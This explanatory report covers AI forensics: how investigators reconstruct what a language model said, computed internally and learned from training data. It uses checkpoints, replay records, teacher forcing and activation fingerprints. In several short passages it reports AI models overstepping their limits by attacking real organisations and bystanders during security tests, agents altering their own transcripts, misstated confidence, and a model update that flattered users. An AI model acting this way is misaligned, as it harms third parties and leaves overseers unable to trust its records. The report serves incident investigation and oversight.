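# Reconstructing what an AI model would have said in the past, and which training data shaped it

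## What has to be reconstructed, and how exactly

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Companies build chat assistants, customer-service tools and coding agents on such models. When one of these systems gives a harmful answer, someone may have to work out what happened, often after the company has switched to a newer model. This work is called AI forensics. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) reserve the term for work that begins after an incident, has to withstand challenge in court or before a regulator, and is limited to whatever access the investigator has.

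Investigators differ in what they can access. A firm that runs an assistant on another company's model has the logs and its own instructions to the assistant, but no copy of the model. The developer has the model and its training data. A regulator may start with only a few reported outputs. Government researchers also investigate models. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt one of the UK AI Security Institute's own tests in simulation, after a model had used the original test to attack people who had no part in it. Courts ask about training data in copyright suits. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including the *New York Times* suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, in which the main issue is whether the model stored the protected text.

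Developers also investigate faults in their own products, and even full access does not guarantee that they will find the cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes an update OpenAI released in April 2025 that made its GPT-4o model flatter users. Afterwards, the company could only hypothesize that several changes to training, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause the flattery.

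### Four questions

An investigator may want to know what the model said, what it would have said given a different input, what it computed internally, or which training data made it answer as it did. Answering one of these questions rarely answers another.

All four came up in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic's Claude models had reached the open internet during security exercises and broken into real organisations' systems. In the transcripts, the models repeatedly wrote that their surroundings were a simulation. In July 2026 Anthropic took those statements as evidence of what the models believed, but in September it conceded that this had been too strong. By then its investigators had edited the evidence in the transcripts and rerun the models from chosen points. Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking when the edits made a simulation less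 plausible, and stopped only when they left no ambiguity. Another model had stopped its attack in the original run once it recognised that the target was real, but it continued in most reruns, so its decision to stop may have been luck.

The other two questions got weaker answers. Analysis of Mythos 5's internal activity suggested, only weakly, that some of its written statements were more confident than its internal state. Anthropic also searched the model's training for the source of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause.

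Existing forensic techniques work better for some questions about an AI system than for others. Staeves and colleagues matched each question an investigator might ask with the traces that bear on it, and assessed whether existing techniques can do the analysis. They judged established techniques sufficient for working out what users and the system did from chat histories and logs. They found that investigators need new techniques to determine how training data affected the finished model.

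### How a model learns and how it writes

Training starts from a very large collection of text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model is a long chain of arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition. Its result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which start out random. Training then repeats one step many thousands of times, each time on a new batch of text.

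Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, who published a training run that outsiders can check step by step, describe how they form the batches. They join documents end to end, with a separator token after each, and slice the stream into windows of 4,097 tokens. Every token except the last has a successor to predict, so one window supplies 4,096 predictions. In the forward pass the model computes, at each position, how probable each token in its vocabulary is as the next one. A single number, the loss, then measures how badly the predictions went:

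$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(\text{true next token}_i \mid \text{text before it})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $N$ for the number of predictions in the batch. The loss is high when the model gave low probability to the tokens that came next.

A second pass runs backwards through the same arithmetic to compute the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight moved slightly. A procedure called the optimizer uses the gradient to shift every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Common optimizers also keep running averages of past gradients, so the size of each shift depends partly on earlier batches. The next step takes the next batch and starts from the new weights, so a document's effect depends on when it appears in training. After this long phase, developers usually train the model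 further on example conversations and on ratings of its answers.

To generate text, the model runs the forward pass alone, with its weights fixed. It reads everything so far, computes a probability for each possible next token, and the surrounding software picks one and appends it. Then the cycle repeats with the text one token longer. Greedy selection always takes the most probable token. Most assistants instead draw at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. If $z_i$ is the model's raw score for token $i$, the probability at temperature $T$ is

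$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

so a low $T$ concentrates the probability on the favourites and a high $T$ spreads it out. Each choice becomes part of the input to the next, which means that two answers that differ in one early token can go entirely separate ways.

### The model and the system around it

A model's weights stay the same from one conversation to the next, and a company can keep a copy for years. Activations are the intermediate values the model computes while it processes a particular text. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that the hardware may overwrite them within a request or between requests. With current tools, investigators usually can't recover them unless someone set up recording beforehand. An investigator who wants to know what went on inside the model needs these activations, and will normally have to recompute them.

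A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved at one moment of training. An investigator can use it to run the model as it was at that moment. Continuing the training as the original run did requires the full training state, which also includes the optimizer's values, the position in the data and the random-number state. In OPEN-1B, the data position alone consists of the number of documents used from each source, the number of passes through each source, and the half-filled window left over when the checkpoint was saved. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, wants developers to preserve the optimizer's values at every checkpoint. He also lists the things that together determine a trained model: the code, the data, the chosen settings, the random numbers drawn, the software versions and the hardware. An outsider can't rebuild the weights from any one of these alone.

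Customers always use a model's weights through a serving system, which adds the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), may insert retrieved documents, applies the sampling settings, and runs on particular software and hardware. Any of these can cause an incident even if the weights don't change. Ezell and colleagues note that in May 2025, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

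Routine settings, such as the maximum answer length, also matter. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) gave one 8-billion-parameter model the same 1,319 school mathematics problems twice, changing only this limit. The model scored 0.08 per cent with a limit of eight tokens and 93.18 per cent with a limit of 1,024. Someone who restored the right weights in December but set the wrong length limit would be studying a system that no customer had used.

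### Why the same sum can give two totals

Even with every component restored, the arithmetic may not repeat exactly. Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. With three digits, 1,230 plus 23.4 comes to 1,250, because the exact answer, 1,253.4, does not fit. Rounding happens after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. The standard illustration comes from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by an AI company. Writing 1e20 for a 1 followed by twenty zeros, a computer gives

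$$(0.1 + 1\mathrm{e}20) - 1\mathrm{e}20 = 0 \qquad\text{but}\qquad 0.1 + (1\mathrm{e}20 - 1\mathrm{e}20) = 0.1$$

In the first case, the 0.1 is lost when it is added to the huge number. In the second, the two huge numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains. Thinking Machines also took eight numbers whose true total is zero, shuffled them 10,000 times, adding them up each time, and got 102 different totals.

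A language model performs enormous numbers of such sums. A graphics processor splits a long sum among thousands of parallel lanes and then combines the partial totals. Another chip may split it differently, and so may the same chip when it handles a different number of requests at once. The resulting discrepancies are tiny and mostly harmless, but they matter when two tokens are almost tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and", where "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. A small numerical shift reverses their order, so greedy selection picks "butter" and the rest of the recipe follows from that word. In training, the discrepancies carry over from step to step, so someone who follows a published training recipe exactly still ends up with slightly different weights.

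A computation is deterministic if it gives the same result each time on the same machine with the same software. It is bitwise reproducible if it also gives the same result, to the last bit, on different hardware. Donaghy and colleagues stress the difference because the "deterministic mode" in most machine-learning software guarantees only determinism. Results can still differ between chips because they may add numbers in a different order, and because some round once and others twice when they multiply two numbers and add a third. The same seed (the starting number that fixes the random choices) also produces three different sequences of random numbers on an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA chip and an Apple chip. To get bitwise reproducibility, the OPEN-1B team had to write its own versions of the basic operations and accept some loss of speed.

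### Three standards of success

How exact a reconstruction needs to be depends on its purpose. This report uses three standards, adapted from overlapping schemes by Verma and by Joshi and colleagues.

The strictest is the same bits: the rerun yields exactly the tokens, or exactly the numbers, of the original. One comparison decides it.

A different requirement is that the reconstruction match the original system's distribution of outputs. Individual answers may vary, but over many runs each kind of answer must turn up as often as it did in the original. Checking this requires repeated sampling and a margin of error fixed in advance. If the original system has been switched off, nobody can draw new samples from it, so the comparison has to rest on answers logged at the time or on evidence that every relevant component is the same.

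The third standard is the same behaviour on a stated test, within a stated tolerance. The wording may change as long as the measured result holds. In an example from Verma, switching on a common speed-up, which reuses earlier computation when prompts begin with the same text, changed the wording of 46.9 per cent of one model's answers to mathematics problems, while average accuracy changed by 0.1 percentage points. But 1.5 per cent of the problems went from right to wrong, and nearly as many went from wrong to right. A reconstruction can therefore pass a test of average behaviour and still fail to reproduce the one answer in dispute.

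Sources differ somewhat on which standard engineers should aim for. Joshi and colleagues argue against exact repetition as the default, because a model can give a range of answers and fixing a single one hides the rare dangerous ones. Verma considers forensic audits one proper use of exact replay. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because investigators may need to know both whether a system gave a particular answer and how likely it was to give answers of that kind.

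### An invented case

The worked examples from here on use numbers from an invented case. A company runs a customer assistant on a model with 8 billion parameters (weights). On 3 March the assistant gives a customer a dangerous instruction, and an inquiry starts in December. The developer trained the model on 400 billion tokens from 400 million documents, in 100,000 steps, and saved the full training state every 1,000 steps.

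Documents in this invented case therefore average 1,000 tokens. Each training step used 4 million tokens, or about 4,000 documents, and adjusted all 8 billion weights. There are 100 saved states, and the model trained on about 4 million documents between one and the next.

If the transcript survives, it shows what the assistant said on 3 March, and no computation is needed. If the transcript is missing or disputed, a rerun can replace it only if it reproduces the original run bit for bit, including the same random draws if the assistant sampled its tokens.

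Suppose the inquiry asks instead what the assistant would have said if the system prompt had carried a warning. Because random sampling can produce different answers to the same question, the reconstruction should match the original system's distribution of answers. If investigators asked the restored system the question 1,000 times with the warning added and got the dangerous instruction 20 times, they could estimate the rate at 2 per cent, with a margin of error from roughly 1 to 3 per cent.

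Ideally, the reconstruction of the model's internal activity on 3 March would match the original bit for bit. An exact match becomes necessary if the dangerous word was only slightly more probable than the alternative, as in the example of the eggs and the butter. A less detailed claim, such as that the model internally represented the request as hazardous, needs only a stated test whose result doesn't change with differences in rounding.

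The question about training data concerns a model that never saw certain documents. Nobody trained that model, so there is no original to match. Two training runs with different seeds would also differ somewhat even on identical data, so investigators can only compare distributions over several runs, or results on a stated test such as the probability of the dangerous instruction. They need bit-for-bit reproduction when they want to recover a state of the real run that the developer did not save. To recover step 41,300, they would load the saved state from step 41,000 and repeat 300 steps. To check the result, they could continue to step 42,000 and compare their weights, bit for bit, with the saved ones.

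## The records an investigation needs

By December, the inquiry in the invented case can use only the records that the operator and the developer happened to keep. It first has to find out which weights produced the reply to the customer on 3 March, and a log entry with the model's name may not be enough to identify them.

### The same name, different weights

In ordinary software security, a report of a flaw can cite a hash of the affected program, a short code computed from the file that changes if even one bit of the file changes. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) contrasts this with hosted AI models, where a public name only routes a request to a service. The provider can change the weights, system prompt, safety filters or hardware without changing the name. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter users,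 and the model kept the same label throughout.

OpenAI also returns a code called a system fingerprint, which is meant to identify the serving configuration. Ristea and Mavroudis analysed 69,600 observations of it, covering six model names over two months. They found that none of the names, including those with a date, was stable enough to base a safety claim on. A new fingerprint doesn't show what changed, so the weights may still be the same.

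Outsiders can instead look for changes in the answers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a study in which researchers queried 189 hosted endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months and compared the token probabilities returned. They concluded that undisclosed changes were pervasive, even for models whose weights anyone can download. They had no independent record of the real changes, so they flagged only shifts that were large both in absolute terms and for that endpoint.

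In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) sent identical prompts to gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 in September 2025 and September 2026, 5,400 times each. The prompts asked how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. The overall pattern of bias had changed, although no single bias changed clearly enough to pass the strictest test. Facchini could not tell whether the provider had replaced the weights or only changed how it served them. The 2025 responses also lacked any field identifying the model that produced them, so the only evidence that they came from gpt-4.1 is the code that collected them.

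In the invented case, investigators therefore need the developer's own deployment records. If the developer logged the hash of the weights it was serving on 3 March, investigators can check a stored copy against it. If no copy survives, nobody can rebuild the weights from the hash.

### What an exact replay requires

The serving software uses a chat template to mark off the system prompt, earlier turns, retrieved documents and the customer's message, and a program called the tokenizer cuts the result into tokens. Verma recommends keeping the raw bytes of the prompt, the tokenizer's version and the exact template, because a formatting change can alter the tokens. If the operator kept only what the customer typed, investigators have to guess the rest, and a harmless answer on the rerun may only mean that they guessed wrong. The missing text is hard to recover later because a retrieved web page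 may have changed since March.

An investigation needs a record of the software versions used to run the model, because they can affect its output. Verma cites a survey by Pape and colleagues in which one model's score on school mathematics problems varied by 16.6 percentage points across five serving programs. When Verma changed only the library that computes attention, the step in which a model draws on earlier tokens, the text changed on 39 to 55 per cent of prompts, depending on the model. Rerunning one of the models with the same library changed the text on less than 1 per cent of prompts. An investigator who doesn't know which library was in use therefore can't treat a mismatch between a transcript and a rerun as a sign that someone altered the transcript.

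The record also needs the driver version, the type and number of chips, and how the software split the model among them, because all of these can change the reduction order (the order in which the computer adds up long sums). These details are easily left out. The experiment log behind *Checkpoint Reload Explains Most of the Measured State Gap* (2026) includes a compatibility version for NVIDIA's software but neither the exact driver nor the chip model, so anyone replaying that experiment would have to try candidate machines.

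The record should include the number format of the weights, because operators often round the weights they serve to save memory. An investigator who instead loads the developer's unrounded weights is testing a slightly different model from the one that was served.

Two further fields, the state of the server's cache and the makeup of the batch, depend on other customers' requests. Reusing cached computation for prompts with the same beginning can change an answer's wording, and what is in the cache depends on earlier requests. Verma tested the effect of batching by running one prompt alone and in four different batches, always with greedy selection. In a batch of eight, the answer diverged at token 58, while the other three batches gave the original answer. Repeat tests gave different counts, so this shows that the effect can happen but not how often. Without a trace of the batch, investigators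 may be unable to reproduce an answer that depended on a near-tie between possible tokens. They don't need that trace if the serving software has batch invariance, which means that a request's result does not depend on which other requests are processed with it.

The last fields are the sampling settings and the random state. Without the temperature, investigators can't compute the probabilities from which the assistant drew its tokens. With the temperature but not the random state, they can compute how likely the dangerous instruction was, but they can't show that the assistant would have produced it.

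Verma distinguishes a run record from a replay bundle. The run record holds versions, settings and hashes, which are enough to rerun the model under the intended conditions. The bundle adds prompts, outputs, random states, batch and cache traces, and an image of the software environment. Even a complete bundle can't guarantee identical tokens, because some operations may not be deterministic, but it helps investigators find out why a replay failed. Recording all this takes almost no extra effort while the model runs. Verma advises creating the record before launch, since one reconstructed afterwards can omit the condition that mattered.

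### What resuming training requires

Answering questions about training requires other files. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) lists what its software saves so that a training run can resume, using a model with 166.7 billion parameters as the example.

| Saved item | Bytes per parameter | Size in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 4 | 621.10 GiB |
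| Running average of the gradients | 4 | 621.10 GiB |
| Running average of the squared gradients | 4 | 621.10 GiB |
| Optimizer's step counters, recent losses and gradient sizes | negligible | under 0.04 GiB |
| Position in the data, random-number state, counters, configuration, list of data files | negligible | under 0.04 GiB |

The total is 1,863 GiB. The position in the data and the random-number state take up almost none of it, so saving space is no reason to drop them.

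The two running averages belong to Adam, a widely used optimizer. If $g_t$ is a weight's gradient at step $t$, Adam computes

$$m_t=m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)(g_t-m_{t-1}),\qquad v_t=v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)(g_t^2-v_{t-1}),\qquad \theta_t=\theta_{t-1}-\eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

Here $\theta$ is the weight, $\eta$ the learning rate, and $\epsilon$ a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how slowly older gradients fade from the averages, and the hats mark averages that have been corrected for starting at zero.

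Someone who tries to continue the invented run with only the weights from step 41,000 has to restart Adam with its averages at zero. After bias correction, the first update is almost exactly $\eta\,g/|g|$, so every weight moves by the full learning rate, however small its gradient. In the original run, the size of each move also depended on many earlier batches, so the two runs diverge at the first step.

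Released weights are often rounded as well. Tao and colleagues save 4-byte weights and rebuild the 2-byte working copy each time they load them. Nobody can recover the 4-byte values from the 2-byte ones.

Loading software reads ahead, which also complicates saving the position in the data. At the time of a save, the software is holding text that it has started to process but not yet delivered to the model. The loader described in *Zephon* (2026) processes that text again when training resumes and discards the part it had already delivered. It also combines the positions from all the machines into one record, so training can resume on a different number of chips.

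There is some evidence that a complete list works. *SOLAR* (2026) disrupted a training run by raising the learning rate eightfold, then restored the weights, the optimizer's values, the learning-rate schedule, the number-format settings, the random states and the data position. The restored run used the same training samples as the undisturbed run and followed it to within 3 parts in 10 million, which does not establish a bit-for-bit match.

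Data from later stages of training may not be kept. *PAST* (Feng, Feng and Chen, 2026) trains a model partly on answers the model has just written. Its checkpoints save the trainable parts of the model, the optimizer state, the data position and the random states, but the procedure discards the generated answers after each cycle. Unless someone logs those answers separately, an investigator who wants to see that part of the training data would have to generate it again.

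### What it costs to keep

For the invented model, the sums are short:

$$8\times10^9\times 2\ \text{bytes}=16\ \text{GB},\qquad 8\times10^9\times 14\ \text{bytes}=112\ \text{GB},\qquad 100\times112\ \text{GB}\approx 11\ \text{TB}$$

The first figure is for the released weights, the second for one full training state, and the third for all 100 saved states. The figure of 14 bytes per parameter matches *ExCP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which lists 99 GB for a model with 7 billion parameters. At the 12 bytes per parameter given by Tao and colleagues, the 100 states would total 9.6 TB. The training text, at 4 bytes per token, would add only 1.6 TB.

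Li and colleagues estimate that storing about 11 TB on a general cloud server costs $5,000 a month. They also compress checkpoints by storing the changes from one to the next, discarding small values and rounding the rest. This made the checkpoints of a 410-million-parameter model about 70 times smaller, with almost no loss of performance. Investigators can use the compressed checkpoints to test a model's behaviour, but they can't recover the original files exactly.

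Saving takes little time. *Goku* (Ge, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that saving a video model with 8 billion parameters, spread over thousands of chips, halts training for less than four seconds. *Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training* (2026) describes one way to keep the pause short, which is to copy the state into ordinary memory and write it to disk while training continues. Saving the much larger model in *FlashNext-RL* (2026), whose full state occupies 923 GB, took about 70 seconds. Even at that pace, the 100 saves of the invented run would take less than two hours.

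Deletion is the bigger threat. *SOLAR* saved the state of its 1-billion-parameter model every 1,000 updates, as the invented developer does, with a training-time overhead of 0.59 per cent. It kept only the two latest states, because it needed them only to recover from failures. *FlashNext-RL* keeps the full state on the training machine's own disk, so the state is lost if someone replaces the machine. Ordinary logs get lost too. *Reversible Foundations* (Shravan, 2026), which reports on the training of a 120-billion-parameter model, marks which claims rest on session records that never reached durable storage.

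Investigators who receive a checkpoint should open it with care. *Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training* warns that the default file format of PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, can run hidden code when a file is loaded.

### Logging little and recomputing the rest

A developer can't know in advance which internal values investigators will need, and storing all of them would take far more space than the checkpoints. *Hindsight Logging for Model Training* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes Flor, a tool that saves checkpoints in the background during training and records little else. A developer who later needs other values adds a logging instruction to the training code and runs it again. Flor skips the stretches that don't contain the new instruction by loading their saved end states, and recomputes only the rest. The developer can cap the slowdown during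 training, for example at 7 per cent.

Some values, such as activations, are computed during the skipped steps, so recovering them requires rerunning the training loop. Periodic checkpoints still help, because separate machines can start from different checkpoints. In the invented example, if each machine were as powerful as the original cluster, 100 machines could each rerun 1,000 steps and cover the whole run in about a hundredth of the original time.

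Garcia and colleagues also found that automatic saving can miss items such as the learning-rate schedule. When that happens, Flor reruns the program from the beginning, loading saved results for the parts that need the most computation, and this rebuilds the missing item. The method was developed when models were much smaller, and it recovers the original values only if the repeated steps give the same results as the first time.

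### Retired models and the law

Models can become unavailable within a year. Of the four models that Facchini tested in September 2025, two had been retired a year later and a third was no longer available through the same route. In their documents, providers promised between zero and six months' notice, but in both cases that Facchini could check, the provider did not keep to the promised period.

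Retirement ends public access to a model, but the developer may still hold the weights. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. This promise would protect the 16 GB of weights in the invented case. It does not cover the optimizer's values, the training data or the serving software, and it gives outside investigators no right of access.

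Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit, to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. It lists specific fields only for certain biometric systems, and doesn't require the kind of replay record Verma describes. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use the systems. Article 18 requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years, but this doesn't cover weights or checkpoints.

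These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules. Article 53 already requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training process and data, but it does not require them to keep checkpoints either.

An ordinary customer assistant would usually fall outside the high-risk category. Even if the high-risk duties applied to the invented assistant, the operator would have had to keep the logs from 3 March for only six months, until 3 September. It could lawfully have deleted them three months before the inquiry began.

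The table sets out what investigators could still learn from different sets of surviving records.

| What survives | What it can still answer | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Model name and date | Which service the operator called | Which weights answered |
| Transcript alone | What the assistant said | How likely that answer was, and what produced it |
| Weights, full prompt and transcript | What the model computed, up to rounding | Whether the original numbers were the same to the last bit |
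| Weights, system prompt and serving settings, but no transcript | What the system tends to say, including to altered prompts | What it told this customer |
| Weights and a complete replay bundle | Whether a rerun gives the same tokens | Which training data lay behind them |
| Training data alone | Whether a document was available for training | Whether it affected the answer |
| Final weights and training data | An estimate of which documents mattered | The model's state at earlier steps |
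| Full training states, ordered data and training code | States between the saved ones, and how training might have gone without certain documents | Exact values, if the repeated steps do not match the original bit for bit |

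## Recomputing internal activity from a saved transcript

An investigator who has the right weights and a complete transcript can recompute the model's internal activity, up to rounding error, without generating any text. In this method, called teacher forcing, the investigator runs the recorded tokens through the model, including those of the answer. At each position the software feeds in the next recorded token, even if the model would now pick a different one.

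Running the same model on a saved transcript can reproduce its internal activity because the model's computation at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position. In the original conversation, the assistant chose token 57 of its answer after processing the prompt and tokens 1 to 56. The transcript has the same tokens in the same order, so the calculation is the same. Since all the tokens are already known, the hardware can process every position at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that this is often three to five times faster than generating text. One pass gives the activations at every layer and, for every position, the probability of each token in the vocabulary.

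Rounding still varies between machines, but it can't change the text as it can when a model generates a new answer, because the model is given each recorded word regardless of which word it would have chosen.

The method needs both the weights and an intact transcript. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes the report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, whose investigators had transcripts but could not query the main model involved. The agents had also altered small parts of some transcripts. Even with the weights, running an altered transcript would have given activations for a text the model never processed.

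### What the token probabilities settle

Suppose that in the invented case the developer had two versions in service on 3 March, A and B, and its records don't show which one answered. The dangerous answer is 200 tokens long, and investigators run it through both. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithms add up:

$$\log P(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{200}\log p(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

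Here $x$ is the full prompt and $y$ the answer. Under version A the tokens average −0.3 nats (units of the natural logarithm), and under version B −0.5. Therefore

$$P_A=e^{-60}\approx 9\times10^{-27},\qquad P_B=e^{-100}\approx 4\times10^{-44},\qquad \frac{P_A}{P_B}=e^{40}\approx 2\times10^{17}$$

Both versions were very unlikely to write exactly this text. That isn't evidence against either, because a model could phrase a 200-token answer in a vast number of ways, each of them improbable. The evidence is the ratio of the two probabilities, and by Bayes' rule investigators multiply their starting odds by it. Someone who had thought B a million times more likely than A would now have to think A more than 200 billion times more likely than B.

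The ratio is so large because a gap of 0.2 nats per token adds up over 200 tokens. If B were only a light revision of A and the gap were 0.01, the ratio would be $e^{2}$, or about 7, which would be only weak evidence.

All this assumes that either A or B wrote the answer, so A may look convincing just because B fits worse. If the developer was also testing a version C on some customers, and the answer averages −0.2 under C, then the answer is $e^{20}$ times as likely under C as under A.

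Investigators can partly guard against this by having A answer similar questions, computing the same average for each answer, and checking whether −0.3 is normal. If the disputed answer's average is far outside A's usual range, the answer probably came from another version or another prompt. An average inside the range is less conclusive, because an altered model can be adjusted to match the original. Karvonen and colleagues rounded the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model to 4 bits, then adjusted the temperature until the average matched that of the original model. Detectors based on the average did little better than chance. The average also depends on the subject matter, since a list of consecutive numbers is far more predictable than a list of random ones.

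The comparison also requires the right sampling settings. The model's raw probabilities correspond to a temperature of 1, as *BEAVER* (2025) notes, so if the assistant ran at 0.7, investigators have to rescale the scores first. Serving software often discards all but the most likely tokens before it draws one. If a recorded token falls well outside that shortlist under version B, it almost rules B out. A correct match doesn't date the text, because an answer that someone generated with version A in June would score just as well as one from 3 March.

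### Checking a text within a tolerance

A much stricter check is possible if the operator logged the random seed. Much serving software draws a token by adding a random number to each token's score and taking the highest total:

$$\text{chosen token}=\arg\max_i\,(z_i+T\,g_i)$$

Here $z_i$ is the model's raw score for token $i$, $T$ is the temperature and $g_i$ is the random number, which the seed fixes. Investigators recompute the scores by teacher forcing, add the same random numbers and find the token with the highest total. The discrepancy at each position is the amount by which the recorded token's total falls short of the highest, so it is zero if they are the same token. Small discrepancies can come from rounding, but large ones suggest that something else was different.

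Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three open models, with about a million tokens for each configuration. More than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. To find out how large harmless margins get, they ran the same model on two types of chip and split it among chips in different ways. Then they introduced one fault at a time. For the two smaller models, they could detect 4-bit weights or a wrong seed within 100 to 500 tokens, while rounding the cache of earlier computation to 8 bits typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The 200-token answer in the invented case might therefore be long enough to reveal a gross fault, but probably not a subtle one.

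Someone also has to decide how much difference is acceptable. On the largest of the three models, one common serving program differed from the others about as much as the 8-bit cache did. Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main pool of acceptable configurations, but they consider whether to include it the user's decision. They also suggest that a verifier could treat the effect of an 8-bit cache as the limit of what is harmless. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a scheme for auditing AI providers, is stricter, treating a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit precision as an attack. Investigators should set their tolerance before they look at the disputed answer, or they will be tempted to choose one that gives the result they expect.

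Two experts may recompute the same activations and disagree. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure for finding where their results diverge. Each operation in the model has its own error limit, which the researchers measured in advance on four types of chip. The two sides narrow the dispute to smaller and smaller parts of the model until a single operation remains, which a referee can check with little computation. The measured errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the worst case that floating-point arithmetic allows. Loose limits can let a dishonest provider hide deliberate changes. With only the worst-case limits, up to 2.4 per cent of attacks on one 8-billion-parameter model succeeded, but none did with the measured limits.

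Someone would have to measure the errors again before an inquiry could set limits like those, because Yao and colleagues ran their models in 32-bit arithmetic and assistants usually run at 16 bits or fewer. Their procedure also relies on the provider to commit to its result at the time and defend it when challenged.

Cryptographic proofs need no tolerance, but they have required a lot of computation. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system that took 44 minutes per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. *Sable* (2026) is a newer protocol for proving bit-exact inference. Its verifier recomputes the random draws, checks every token and rejects a proof for the wrong weights before doing any heavy computation. Such a proof would help the inquiry only if the assistant had run in the exact arithmetic the protocol covers.

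### Storing activations or recomputing them

The operator could instead have stored the activations in March, but they take up a great deal of space. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2026), in *Sampler Replay*, stored them while training a 4-billion-parameter model on its own answers. A batch of 256 answers, at the limit of 8,192 tokens each, could produce 370 GiB:

$$\frac{370\ \text{GiB}}{256\times 8{,}192\ \text{tokens}}\approx 185\ \text{KiB per token}$$

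The model has 36 layers. The researchers saved the values entering each layer and those entering the final stage, which makes 37 sets of 5 KiB each. They did not save the values computed inside the layers, so even this record is partial.

A token takes 4 bytes, so the activations need about 47,000 times as much space as the text. If the exchange on 3 March was 2,000 tokens long, the transcript would take 8 KB and the activations, at the same ratio, 379 MB, which is easy to store. A service with a million such exchanges a day would produce 379 TB of activations daily, more than thirty times the space needed for all 100 saved training states in the invented case. Aghajohari and colleagues deleted each batch's files after using them.

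Operators can save space by storing the values that enter the model's last calculation instead of the full list of scores. Investigators can recover every token probability from those values if they have the exact weights for that calculation. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the values take 5 KiB per token, compared with 297 KiB for the full list.

Karvonen and colleagues also propose a fingerprint, which compresses thousands of activations into a few numbers using a random projection that roughly preserves distances. Fingerprints revealed 4-bit weights after two tokens. For an 8-billion-parameter model on matching chips, storing less than half a byte per token on average was enough to detect an 8-bit cache. Investigators can use a fingerprint to check that the activations they recompute match the originals, though it contains too few numbers for anyone to read the model's internal activity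 from it. Most operators would probably do best to keep the tokens and a fingerprint and recompute the rest.

A matching fingerprint still doesn't prove that the model wrote the text. A dishonest provider could write an answer by hand, run it through the model and log a valid fingerprint.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that, except for a vanishingly rare choice of weights, someone who has the model can recover a lost prompt exactly from its full activations. They try candidate tokens one position at a time until the activations match. This works as long as the numerical error is less than half the distance between the activations for the right token and those for the nearest wrong one. An operator who deletes customers' messages but keeps the activations can therefore still recover the messages.

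The match between recomputed and original activations depends mainly on whether the weights are the same. Aghajohari and colleagues compared the activations of compressed serving copies with those of an uncompressed copy on the same texts. The gap grew from layer to layer, then shrank near the end. Tokens with almost the same probability under both copies could still have quite different activations in the middle layers, which some interpretability tools read. Token probabilities are easier to check, but a good match on them doesn't guarantee that these activations match.

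Recomputation is also harder for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. The choice can depend on other requests in the batch, so a recomputation may send a token through different sub-networks than the original run did. Aghajohari and colleagues record the original choices and reuse them.

### What investigators can read from activations

Activations are long lists of numbers, and investigators need tools to interpret them. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team now spends more of its time on such investigations. They often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

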